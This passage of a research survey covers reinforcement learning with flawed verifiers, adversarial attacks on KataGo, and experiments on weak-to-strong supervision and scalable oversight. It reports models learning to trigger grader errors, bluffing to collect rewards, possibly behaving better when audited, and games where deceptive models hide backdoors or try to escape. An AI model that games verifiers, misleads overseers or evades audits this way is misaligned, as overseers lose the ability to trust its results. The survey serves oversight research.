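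The model's final score stayed within 1 percentage point of normal at error rates up to 20 percent, and within about 2 points at 30 percent. The uncertainty was larger than those differences, so the true loss at 20 percent could have been almost 3 points. Errors in individual answers seemed to do more damage than errors in whole groups. Plesner and colleagues also tried replacing the tests with language models that guessed the test results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter grader and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, compared with 0.900 for the real tests.

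*Rate or Fate?* (2026) provides a theory of random verifier errors based on J = 1 − (false-positive rate) − (false-negative rate). For example, if the rates are 20 and 30 percent, J is 0.5. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, the theory predicts that learning is slower when J is positive, does not occur when J is zero, and collapses when J is negative.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) found that J and the overall error rate are poor predictors of training results when a verifier's errors follow a pattern. In its arithmetic tasks, a verifier that also accepted any answer containing the word "python" left the trained model with 0.6 percent accuracy, versus 85.6 percent with a correct verifier. When the trigger for false acceptance was instead an answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3 percent. A trigger that worked only half the time was too unreliable for the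 model to exploit.

Gupta and Joshi argue that distinguishing random from systematic errors resolves most of the conflict, because a model can learn to trigger a systematic error but not a random one. This explains a lot, but there are exceptions for both kinds of error. The MBPP tests accept the same wrong programs every time, yet Zhang found no clear loss of ability from training on them. One Llama model collapsed when random errors reversed 30 percent of its rewards.

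Li and colleagues propose a more precise distinction, based on the number of questions for which a verifier accepts the same mistake. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, from 2 × 2 to 9 × 9. For each problem, the verifier accepted the right answer and one wrong answer, so the number of errors was fixed. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer.

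If the verifier accepts 37 for only one of the 64 problems, each rejection on the other 63 makes the network less likely to output 37 on any problem, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. If the verifier accepts 37 for all 64, nothing makes that output less likely.

Before training, about 13 percent of accepted answers were wrong. This fell to 2.5 percent when each problem had its own wrong answer, and rose to an average of 16 percent when all the problems shared one. Accuracy ended at 97 percent in the first case and 84 percent in the second. Results with the shared answer ranged from 2 to 56 percent across ten runs, and half of those runs ended below the starting level. Larger training steps led to much more exploitation, but in every setup where training converged, the model exploited widely shared errors more than isolated ones. The effect disappeared when each problem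 had its own copy of the model.

This fits the other experiments fairly well. In Zhang's study, the wrong programs differed from problem to problem, so the model could not turn them into a general strategy. But listing trains by name works on every train puzzle, and citing extra features works on every explanation. The weak rubric grader's tendencies were also consistent across questions. Li and colleagues treat the idea as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet varied this factor on its own in a large language model.

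### When a test can confirm only one verdict

A test can prove that a program has a bug, but passing a few tests doesn't prove that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied what happens when models judge whether a Python function is correct and can be rewarded for either answer. A model received a reward of r if it called the function buggy and gave an input on which the function failed. It received b for calling the function correct, with no further check.

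When a function is buggy, the model can bluff by calling it correct, which always earns a reward of b. If it instead tries to show the bug, it succeeds with probability p and earns r for a success, so it earns pr on average. With p = 0.7, r = 1 and b = 0.8, the honest attempt earns 0.7 on average and the bluff earns 0.8, so training favors the bluff.

In code, logic and arithmetic tasks, no run that started with pr greater than b ended with the model almost always bluffing. Some runs that started slightly below that threshold also recovered, because the model got better at honest attempts before bluffs replaced them. But setting the reward for finding bugs too high caused the opposite error, and when pr was three times b, the models called about half of the correct programs buggy.

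### Right answers that tests reject

False negatives can make a verifier useless for measuring strong models, even though they don't reward wrong answers. Suppose a set of tests rejects 5 percent of right answers and accepts no wrong ones. If a model is right half the time, about 5 percent of its apparent failures are actually right answers. If it is right 95 percent of the time, the share rises to 49 percent.

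This happened to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems that developers used to compare coding models. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4 percent:

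- **Narrow tests (35.5 percent)** required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem's tests looked for a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned.
- **Wide tests (18.8 percent)** checked for extra work. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, and the tests covered all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- **Other flaws** affected the remaining 5.1 percent.

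About 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark, are flawed, so an honest solver that could not guess the hidden requirements could score at most about 84 percent. The best models had already reached 80.9 percent. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, in at least one case apparently by remembering later documentation of the software. On such problems, models scored higher because they had seen the answer, not because they were better at programming.

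OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in its place. It later audited that one too, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company withdrew its endorsement. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit that estimated 15 to 24 percent of the tasks are unsolvable.

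Strict tests can still accept wrong solutions. Gupta and Joshi report that, for 28.5 percent of a sample of SWE-bench Verified problems, an automated attacker found wrong solutions that passed the tests. Adding requirements made the tests reject correct solutions, but they still missed some wrong ones.

In training, false negatives waste good attempts and can teach odd habits. When one checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese. Math checkers also often reject correct answers. In an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, 38.5 percent were correct, and most of those were written in a form the checker didn't recognize.

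### Repairing the verifier

The best repair depends on which errors the model can exploit. In Zhang's experiment, replacing the original tests with about 100 others per problem removed the inflated reward but hardly improved the model. In the experiment by Helff and colleagues, one extra check, renaming the trains, removed almost the entire gap. It worked like a hidden test because the model could not know the new names in advance. In the multiplication experiment, repairs that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. Li and colleagues therefore recommend first fixing the mistakes that a model repeats across many questions.

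Stronger graders help, though often less than their accuracy suggests. Gupta and Joshi describe an answer checker that was far more accurate than a standard rule-based one but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. Another method used a small language model to check only the answers that the rules rejected. It added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6 percent slower.

Developers can also train a grader to resist phrases known to fool it. In one experiment, this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search then found other phrases that fooled the improved graders 8.75 to 31 percent of the time.

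If a verifier's error rate is known, developers can correct the training updates instead of the verifier. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces two such corrections. In a test where the verifier rejected right answers because of their format, Gupta and Joshi report a score of 31.2 with one of the corrections and 20.4 without it. The same correction failed in another study, where the answer key contained the model's own typical mistakes. Nobody has tested it against errors that a model can learn to trigger.

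Combining several graders helps less when they make the same mistakes, as language models tend to do. If nine graders are each wrong 20 percent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong only 2 percent of the time. But one study found that nine leading language models provided only about as much information as two independent votes. Two such votes, with ties broken at random, are wrong 20 percent of the time, the same as one grader. Better ways of combining votes exist, but Gupta and Joshi found no study that had tested them in reinforcement learning.

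Finding a verifier's flaws before training takes fewer resources than finding them later. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), Zhang does this by fuzzing, feeding the verifier many deliberately strange outputs to see which wrong ones it accepts. Zhang also sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and looked for those that passed the original tests but failed additional ones. These samples predicted quite accurately which problems' tests would reward wrong programs during training, but not how much harm those rewards would do. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of those rewards.

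Arunkumar and colleagues measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two explanations. The verifier that checked only the decision did so 50 percent of the time, no better than chance, and the one that ignored padding did so 21 percent. They also recorded whether each verifier tended to score explanations too high or too low. The error rate alone would have been misleading here too, because a verifier with 30 percent random errors made more wrong choices than the one that ignored padding but gave the model no trick to learn.

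An audit before training can miss mistakes that the model starts to make later. Moya and colleagues prove that the training record alone can't reliably reveal them. Suppose the verifier accepts both 47 and 53 as answers to a question, and one of them is wrong. The record of questions, answers and rewards is the same whichever answer is wrong, so no program that relies only on that record can reliably identify the wrong one.

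Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign in the model's probabilities. They had the model write answers with access to the rubric, then measured how likely it would have been to write the same answers without it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's score did. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, but it doesn't identify which accepted answers are wrong.

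Moya and colleagues instead check some of the accepted answers for correctness and use the results to adjust the training updates. In their language-model experiment, correctness had been falling while the reward rose, and the adjustment reversed the fall. Such checks may have to be frequent. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a perfect verifier had to replace the flawed one every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the words that triggered the flaw.

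## Weak adversaries that beat superhuman Go engines

The rules of Go never score a loss as a win, so KataGo learned from a verifier without the errors that mislead language models. It still has weaknesses that a poor player can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs that lose to amateurs but win most of their games against KataGo, the strongest Go engine available to the public (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2023). They call these programs adversarial policies because each one learns to make a particular opponent fail rather than to play well.

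### Training against a frozen opponent

KataGo learned from games against itself, using a method based on AlphaZero's. Wang and colleagues trained an adversary with a similar method but kept KataGo frozen, so only the adversary learned. The adversary could make only legal moves. It could also run KataGo's network on any position, as anyone with a copy of the engine can, but it had no access to the network's parameters.

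The researchers changed the usual training loop in three ways:

1. The adversary learns only from its own moves. Learning from KataGo's moves as well would teach it to play like KataGo.
2. When the adversary searches ahead, its own network suggests its moves and KataGo's network predicts the replies. An ordinary search would assume that both players choose moves in the same way, so it would miss mistakes that only KataGo makes.
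3. The opponent gets harder. The adversary starts with a random network and plays an early version of KataGo that doesn't search. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to later versions, and then to versions that search more.

The adversary predicts KataGo's replies using KataGo's network alone, although the real KataGo usually searches before it moves. Simulating that search would make the predictions more accurate, but if KataGo made 4,096 visits per move (a visit is one simulation in its tree search), the adversary would need about 4,096 times as much computation.

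### The passing attack

Training the first adversary took the equivalent of one V100 graphics processor running for 20.4 days, or 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. At that setting, KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) describes how the adversary beats KataGo. The adversary secures one corner, lets KataGo take the rest of the board, places a few stones in KataGo's area, and then passes. KataGo seems to be far ahead and passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, an empty area that touches both colors belongs to nobody, so the adversary's few stones keep most of KataGo's territory from counting.

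Suppose the adversary, playing Black, holds a corner of 60 points and has 10 stray stones elsewhere. KataGo has 50 stones, and the other 241 points are empty and connected. Two human players would remove the stray stones and give KataGo 301 points. Under computer scoring, the adversary leads 70 to 50 and wins even after White's 7.5 points of compensation.

Some Go players objected that the attack was not a real exploit because it works only under computer rules. Gleave and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained mostly under those rules and has no built-in information about how people play. That is a fair answer, but the attack has little bearing on Go as people play it, and it is easy to stop. Wang and colleagues added a rule that keeps KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside territory it can't lose. The adversary then lost all 1,000 test games, so they trained another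 against the patched engine.

### The cyclic attack

In Go, connected stones of one color form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent who fills all of them captures the group. The new adversary uses this rule in five steps:

1. It builds a small group, just able to survive, in an area that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds the group with a ring of its own stones.
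3. The adversary loosely surrounds the ring from outside.
4. It fills the ring's liberties one at a time, while KataGo plays elsewhere.
5. It captures the whole ring, which usually decides the game.

KataGo misses many chances to save the ring that a person would take. It typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The adversary made 600 visits per move in these tests against KataGo without the patch:

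| KataGo's search | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 visits per move | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits per move | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits per move | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits would take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, much more than the first and 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It plays badly in general. Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Wang and colleagues looked for this kind of circle because it shows that the adversary had found a specific weakness. An engine that was stronger than KataGo overall would have beaten the amateurs too.

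The attack also works against other engines. The adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, even though it had not trained against either and its search still predicted their replies as if they were KataGo. One of the researchers, commenting on the LessWrong forum post *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, noted that a person who won 3.5 percent of games against the world's top player would be rated among the 250 best players, but this adversary loses to weak amateurs.

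Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot nine extra stones, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when their searches used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several more engines.

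### Why self-play did not prevent it

In theory, self-play can produce a strategy that no opponent can exploit. In rock-paper-scissors, that strategy is to choose at random, with each option having a one-third chance. A player that always learns the best reply to its own latest strategy will never find it, because it will keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. If the player instead learns the best reply to the average of everything it has played so far, that average approaches one third for each option.

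Results like this apply to an idealized player that always finds the best reply. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so KataGo can only approximate good replies, using a network trained on a small sample of them. Earlier work had suggested that circles like the one in rock-paper-scissors become rarer as players improve, so researchers still hoped they would mostly disappear among strong Go programs, but the cyclic adversary is a clear exception.

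Playing against a copy also makes some weaknesses hard to find. If neither player recognizes that a large ring can be captured, neither has a reason to attack one, so few losses teach the network to defend its rings. David Wu, KataGo's creator, estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt arise naturally in less than 0.1 percent of games. In professional tournaments, a notable case comes up only every few years.

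### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu proposed a more specific explanation in the comments on the LessWrong post. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighboring points on the board. Such a network could use a simple method to count a group's liberties, passing a running total from stone to stone. If a stone receives a count of 3 from the east and has one liberty of its own, it passes 4 to the west.

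This works for a line of stones, even one with branches. In a ring, however, the message can travel around and lead the network to count the same liberties again. It might then count 10 or 15 liberties for a ring that has 5, and KataGo would not defend it. To avoid this, the network would have to track which stones it had already counted. That takes more of its capacity, and the simple method already works in more than 99.9 percent of games.

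Decent evidence supports this account. When Wu edited positions to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, KataGo's misjudgment consistently disappeared. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, only one of which contained a ring. A few parts of one layer responded very differently, and later training on ring positions changed the same parts. Wu was more than 70 percent confident that the failure was mainly due to the limits of convolutional networks and the rarity of rings.

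The post's author had been "utterly certain" that programs like AlphaGo had properly learned basic ideas such as liberties, so he or she took the failure as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts. Wu's account makes the failure less surprising. The right and wrong ways of counting give the same answer in almost every game KataGo had seen, and the wrong way is easier to compute.

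### Training on the attack

Rings were rare in training, so KataGo's developers added more of them. In December 2022, they began starting 0.08 percent of self-play games from positions where a cyclic attack was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary gradually stopped winning.

But the defense failed when Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*) trained the adversary further against a defended version. The adversary's win rate rose from 0 to 92 percent with only a slight variation on its old strategy, and the training took only 8 percent of the computation used for the defense. In February 2024, Wu added positions from newer attacks to KataGo's training, but another cyclic adversary then won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 network, which used 65,536 search visits per move.

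*Beyond the Board* (Tseng, Tan and colleagues, 2024) also describes a different weakness, the gift attack. The adversary creates a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. KataGo then needs to recapture, but the superko rule forbids it because the move would repeat an earlier position. The delay lets the adversary save a group that had seemed dead.

KataGo's network receives a map of the moves that superko forbids, so it had the information it needed. But the rule almost never changes the best move, so training may have done little to teach the network to use the map. The gift attack was trained with 6 percent as much computation as KataGo, and it won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits per move.

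### Nine rounds of attack and defense

Training against one attack had left KataGo open to the next, so Tseng and colleagues repeatedly trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

After nine rounds, KataGo won most games against each earlier adversary with at least 16 visits per move. The researchers then trained a new adversary from an early version of the original one, without using any of the intermediate versions of KataGo. It won 81 percent of games against the final KataGo at 512 visits per move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits. Training the new adversary took less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the final KataGo.

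The new adversary still attacked a ring. People find the attacks from the different rounds similar and about equally easy to stop. But rings can vary in size, the group they enclose and the surrounding stones, and KataGo's defenses didn't carry over well from one variation to another.

Each version of KataGo still beat the old adversaries, so forgetting doesn't explain the result of this experiment. KataGo had learned to defend against particular attacks without learning the general idea that a ring can be captured. A commenter on the LessWrong post had instead predicted that if KataGo learned to avoid rings in one corner, the adversary would move to another, and KataGo would forget the first defense while learning the second.

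Encouragingly, defending against any fixed attack took relatively little computation. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defenses. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way of finding attacks might let developers train an engine against enough of them that it could also resist new ones. Developers could also train an engine against a varied population of opponents instead of a single copy of itself. Neither approach has yet produced a Go engine that withstands newly trained adversaries.

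### Replacing the convolutional network

If convolution caused the problem, a different kind of network might avoid it. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go engine with a vision transformer, which lets every point on the board exchange information with every other point in a single layer. At 32,768 visits per move, it played at the level of top human professionals, or "just shy of superhuman" according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

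The original adversary, which had never played the transformer engine, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Convolution therefore can't fully explain the vulnerability. The researchers suspect self-play is a cause, because an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may discourage exploration.

Later work suggests that the type of network still matters. Ju, Wu and colleagues tested two networks on 24 openings that already contained a ring (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2025). The original adversary beat a purely convolutional network in 70 percent of games, but beat a network that mixed convolutional and transformer layers in only 24 percent.

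Both networks had learned from a million games between strong human players, so a network can have this weakness without any self-play. This fits the part of Wu's explanation about rare positions, since large rings are unusual in human games too. But Ju and colleagues did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, and KataGo's earlier defenses had also done well against the original adversary before failing against one that had adapted.

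KataGo has since moved to transformers. AI Sensei's *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* reports that the new networks give much stronger analysis at about the same speed and misread fewer complicated fights. No one appears to have published a test of a newly trained adversary against any KataGo network from 2025 or 2026, so we don't know whether the weakness remains.

### What more search buys

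KataGo can also defend itself by searching longer before each move. This helped in every test, but by very different amounts:

| Version of KataGo | Adversary's wins with less search | Adversary's wins with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defense | 97% at 4,096 visits | 72% at 10 million visits |
| December 2023, trained on attack positions | 65% at 4,096 visits | 27% at 65,536 visits |
| After nine rounds of training | 81% at 512 visits | 4% at 4,096 visits |

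Search and training seem to work best together. Without defensive training, KataGo lost most of its games even with more than 2,000 times as much search. After nine rounds of defensive training, eight times as much search almost completely stopped the new adversary. But the final adversary trained during those rounds, using 26 percent as much computation as KataGo, still won 42 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

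More search also makes an attack harder to find. Against the ninth-round KataGo, an adversary needed slightly more than four times as much training to succeed at 1,024 visits as at 256. This isn't a great tradeoff for the defender, who has to run the extra search on every move of every game, while the attacker trains only once. A person who learns the strategy from published games, as Pelrine did, needs almost no computation.

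Tseng and colleagues wanted an engine that took a lot of compute to exploit and never lost through a blunder that a person would avoid. Their defenses increased the compute an attack needed, but every defended engine still lost through such blunders.

### Whether KataGo is superhuman

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* concluded from Pelrine's wins that the best engines should no longer be called superhuman. A commenter objected that Pelrine had used a strategy that took a large training run to discover. The author compared this to using a computer to find a flaw in world champion Magnus Carlsen's favorite chess opening and then beating him with it, which would still count as a win. But the author also thought that only an exceptionally strong player could exploit a flaw in Carlsen's play, while the cyclic adversary beats KataGo without being good at Go.

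Much of this dispute is about what "superhuman" means. Pelrine's wins are consistent with KataGo playing better than the best people under ordinary conditions.

A July 2026 match gives some idea of how large KataGo's ordinary advantage is. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, started each of three games with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. He chose this handicap because "humans simply cannot beat AI in an even game", according to Son in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. Shin lost the first game, then won the second by 4.5 points (Korea JoongAng Daily, *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*) and the third by 11.5.

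Many experts had expected Shin to do worse, and some analysts suggested that people might need six extra stones, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Shin was not confident that he could beat KataGo consistently even with two. Accounts of the games describe ordinary contests over territory, with no sign of a cyclic attack.

Pelrine is a much weaker player than Shin, yet he beat a KataGo bot that had nine extra stones. That bot was an older version, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a handicap that measures the gap between KataGo and the best human players doesn't show how KataGo will do against someone who knows its weaknesses.

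## What games show about weaker overseers

The adversary that beats KataGo loses to amateurs, yet it found a fault that self-play had not fixed. This is good news for oversight, meaning any process by which people or weaker models judge, check or correct a stronger system, because an auditor doesn't have to be better than an AI system at its task to find ways it can fail.

But the attacks on KataGo had three advantages that many auditors lack:

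1. The adversary could play as many games as it needed, and KataGo stayed the same throughout.
2. Training the adversary took only a fraction of the computation used to train KataGo.
3. The rules of Go settled whether an attack had worked, so nobody had to judge KataGo's moves.

### An audit of chess-playing networks

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) had the same advantages when they tested whether 24 small networks had learned the rules of chess. Each network was built like a language model, had 86 million parameters, and learned chess only from lists of moves. The attacker plays White, makes only legal moves, and succeeds as soon as the network replies with an illegal one. In the strongest attack described here, the attacker chooses the move after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply.

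All 24 networks made an illegal move in at least one game. One had trained on 10 million games of random legal moves. It made an illegal move in 17 percent of games when White played the moves to which the network gave the highest probability, 67 percent when White played random moves, and 97 percent against the attacker. But a network trained on 16 million human games did better against random moves, making illegal moves in 11 percent of games, than against the moves it gave the highest probability, where the figure was 29 percent. A tester therefore can't assume that strange inputs are always the hardest.

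### Auditing general language models

Audits of general language models only partly have these advantages. A developer can query a frozen copy of its own model, but outsiders often have to test whatever version the company is running, which may change during a study, as o1-preview may have in Palisade Research's chess tests. Searching is also slower. A model could spend an hour on a single board game in CheatBench, so a search over millions of games would cost a lot.

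Whether an auditor can prove a failure depends on the task. A record of a model's actions can show whether it cheated in one of CheatBench's board games, but no such record can score its answer to someone who asks whether to leave a job. The auditor could have a second language model grade the advice, but a search for low grades would then find good advice that the grader misjudged as well as bad advice.

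A language model may also detect that it is being audited. Its input includes instructions and file names that may reveal the test, and it could then behave better than it would elsewhere. KataGo can't do this because its input is only a position and the rules. A failure found when auditing a language model is still real, but a clean result is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

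### Training on a weaker model's answers

Besides auditing, overseers have to train systems that know more than they do. Games let researchers study this because the experimenter can know the right answer and hide it from the overseer.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with a small language model in the role of the human supervisor. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new questions, and trained a larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They then measured how much of the difference between the two models survived:

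share of gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (ceiling − supervisor's score)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct answers. If the supervisor solves 20 percent of chess puzzles, the student solves 36 percent and the ceiling is 60 percent, the student has recovered 40 percent of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

The students came from the GPT-4 family and worked on three kinds of task. The chess task was to find the best first move in puzzles from the website Lichess.

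| Task | Gap recovered with plain training | Effect of adding intermediate models |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps | Clear improvement |
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20%, often above 50% for the largest students | Small improvement |
| Predicting which response people prefer | About 10% | None |

The last column refers to bootstrapping, in which a small model trains a slightly larger one, which trains the next. Like iterated amplification, it takes many small steps, but no person combines the answers. Bootstrapping helped in chess because large gaps in size between supervisor and student were the problem there. With a given supervisor, bigger students recovered a smaller share of the performance gap in chess, but a larger share on the language questions.

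So the chess results did not predict the results even for other tasks in the same study. Of the three tasks, the results were worst for predicting people's preferences, which is what a reward model does in RLHF and is the closest to alignment practice.

Burns and colleagues suggest that a student can do better than its labels because it has already learned much of the task in pretraining, and the labels mostly show it which task to do. They tested this by rewarding students for confident answers, even when those answers contradicted the labels. On the language questions, with the largest gap between the models, this raised the median recovery from about 25 percent to nearly 80 percent.

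They also give two reasons why their experiments may be too easy. The students' pretraining text contained high-quality human work, while a superhuman model's best knowledge might not appear in any text. And a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, so it could learn to reproduce its supervisors' mistakes instead of giving its own best answer.

### Filtering the weak labels

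Later work gets much better results in chess by discarding doubtful labels. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to read the weak model's internal activity and estimate whether each of its answers was right. The student then learned only from the most trusted answers. The researchers tried this on Lichess puzzles with two families of open models, Qwen3 and OLMo2:

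| Puzzles solved by | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | OLMo2, 1 to 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 6.9% | 28.5% |
| Student, unfiltered labels | 38.1% | 38.3% |
| Student, filtered labels | 44.1% | 41.5% |
| Student, filtered labels through a chain of models | 48.2% | – |
| Student, correct labels | 39.9% | 54.5% |

A Qwen3 student learned more from a weak model's labels than from correct answers, mostly because the two students saw different puzzles. The filter on the weak model's labels tended to keep easier puzzles, and about 95 percent of the labels it kept were correct. A student trained on the same filtered puzzles with the official answers scored 43.6 percent, almost as high as the student trained on the weak labels. In addition, the chess engine Stockfish rated some of the moves that the answer key marked as wrong as good.

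By OpenAI's formula, the OLMo2 student recovered only half of the gap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report 76 percent because they measure from an untrained model's score of zero instead of the weak model's score.

Training the filter also requires correct answers, which in chess came from other Lichess puzzles. The filter still worked on new sets of questions in the same format, but it got worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. An overseer who has no correct answers for anything similar couldn't train such a filter.

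*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is a theoretical analysis of a model that has its own biases and then trains briefly on labels with different biases. In its framework, mixing the two sets of biases generally doesn't lead to the right answer, however much data there is. The paper proposes a method with better theoretical properties, but it is impractical.

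### Two games of deception chess

In these experiments the weaker party was a model, and the stronger one had no reason to mislead it. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes a small trial with people on the forum LessWrong. A weak player, advised by three stronger players, faced a computer. One adviser wanted the weak player to win and the other two wanted the player to lose, but the player didn't know which was which. The setup imitates a person who asks advanced AI systems for help and can't tell which to trust.

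In the first game, the player, Alex, was rated very roughly 800 to 900, and the computer about 1,200 to 1,300. Alex won, but he put a 70 percent probability on one of the dishonest advisers being the honest one. The dishonest advisers had given mostly good advice early on to earn his trust, and one of them talked him out of a queen move that Zane, the honest adviser, had recommended by mistake.

The second player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were much stronger than he was. He was confused by the notation and ran short of time. A dishonest adviser suggested capturing a rook. The honest one called this a horrible blunder, but Max captured it and lost. He said afterwards that he had been sure the first adviser was lying.

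Zane thought the wider gap in skill had helped the dishonest side. Max couldn't follow specific sequences of moves, so the advisers argued about general principles, which made bad suggestions easier to defend. Some commenters considered the confusion and the time limit flaws in the trial. Another replied that people who take advice from advanced AI will also be confused and hurried, so the trial should include both.

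Zane organized only these two games, and neither player played without advisers for comparison. If advice raised a player's chance of winning from 50 to 70 percent, researchers would need about 93 games with advisers and 93 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

### Estimated success rates for oversight

Language models can play many more games than volunteers can. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, had models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and an opponent who tries to defeat it. They gave each model separate Elo ratings for the two roles and compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses. They then estimated how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher, a gap at which voters would prefer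 the stronger model about 91 percent of the time:

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the secret killer | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right side after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the opponent hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

Debate's large apparent lead over the other methods is misleading, because a judge who flips a coin is right half the time. Encouragingly, on three of four sets of questions, stronger models were better judges but no better at winning as debaters. Earlier experiments had also found that debates can make a judge more accurate. But the setup relies on the debaters really opposing each other, and Engels and colleagues warn that advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge.

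The estimates allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Smaller steps make each check easier, but every check has to succeed. Suppose skill at a game rises point for point with general ability, and the game favors the overseer, who beats an equal opponent 91 percent of the time. Against an opponent 400 points stronger, the overseer wins half the time. With one model in between, each check succeeds 76 percent of the time, and both succeed 58 percent of the time. With two in between, all three checks succeed slightly less often, 56 percent of the time.

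If the game favors neither side, a single check succeeds 9 percent of the time, while two smaller checks both succeed only 6 percent of the time. Intermediate models therefore help when the overseer already has an advantage, but can reduce the chance of success when it doesn't.

The percentages in the table come from lines fitted to the results of single games; nobody ran the chains of checks themselves. The models played deceivers only because a prompt told them to. In Backdoor Code, stronger opponents did better because more of their hidden faults worked, and the faults that worked were no harder to spot. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the simulated AI had escaped, so the result depended on which stories that model treated as plausible. The estimates are useful for comparing types of oversight, but not for forecasting how often oversight of a real system would fail.

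### What people learn from engines

An overseer could also learn to understand the stronger system. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* tested this on four chess grandmasters. The researchers looked for patterns in AlphaZero's network that its games showed and human games did not, and kept those that helped another network choose moves. They then picked chess positions that illustrated each pattern. The grandmasters first solved a set of puzzles, next studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for them, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same patterns:

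| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Puzzles in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated it. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king enough for a queen sacrifice to work several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" after seeing it. This grandmaster had found none of AlphaZero's plans in the first four puzzles on that theme, but found two of four afterwards.

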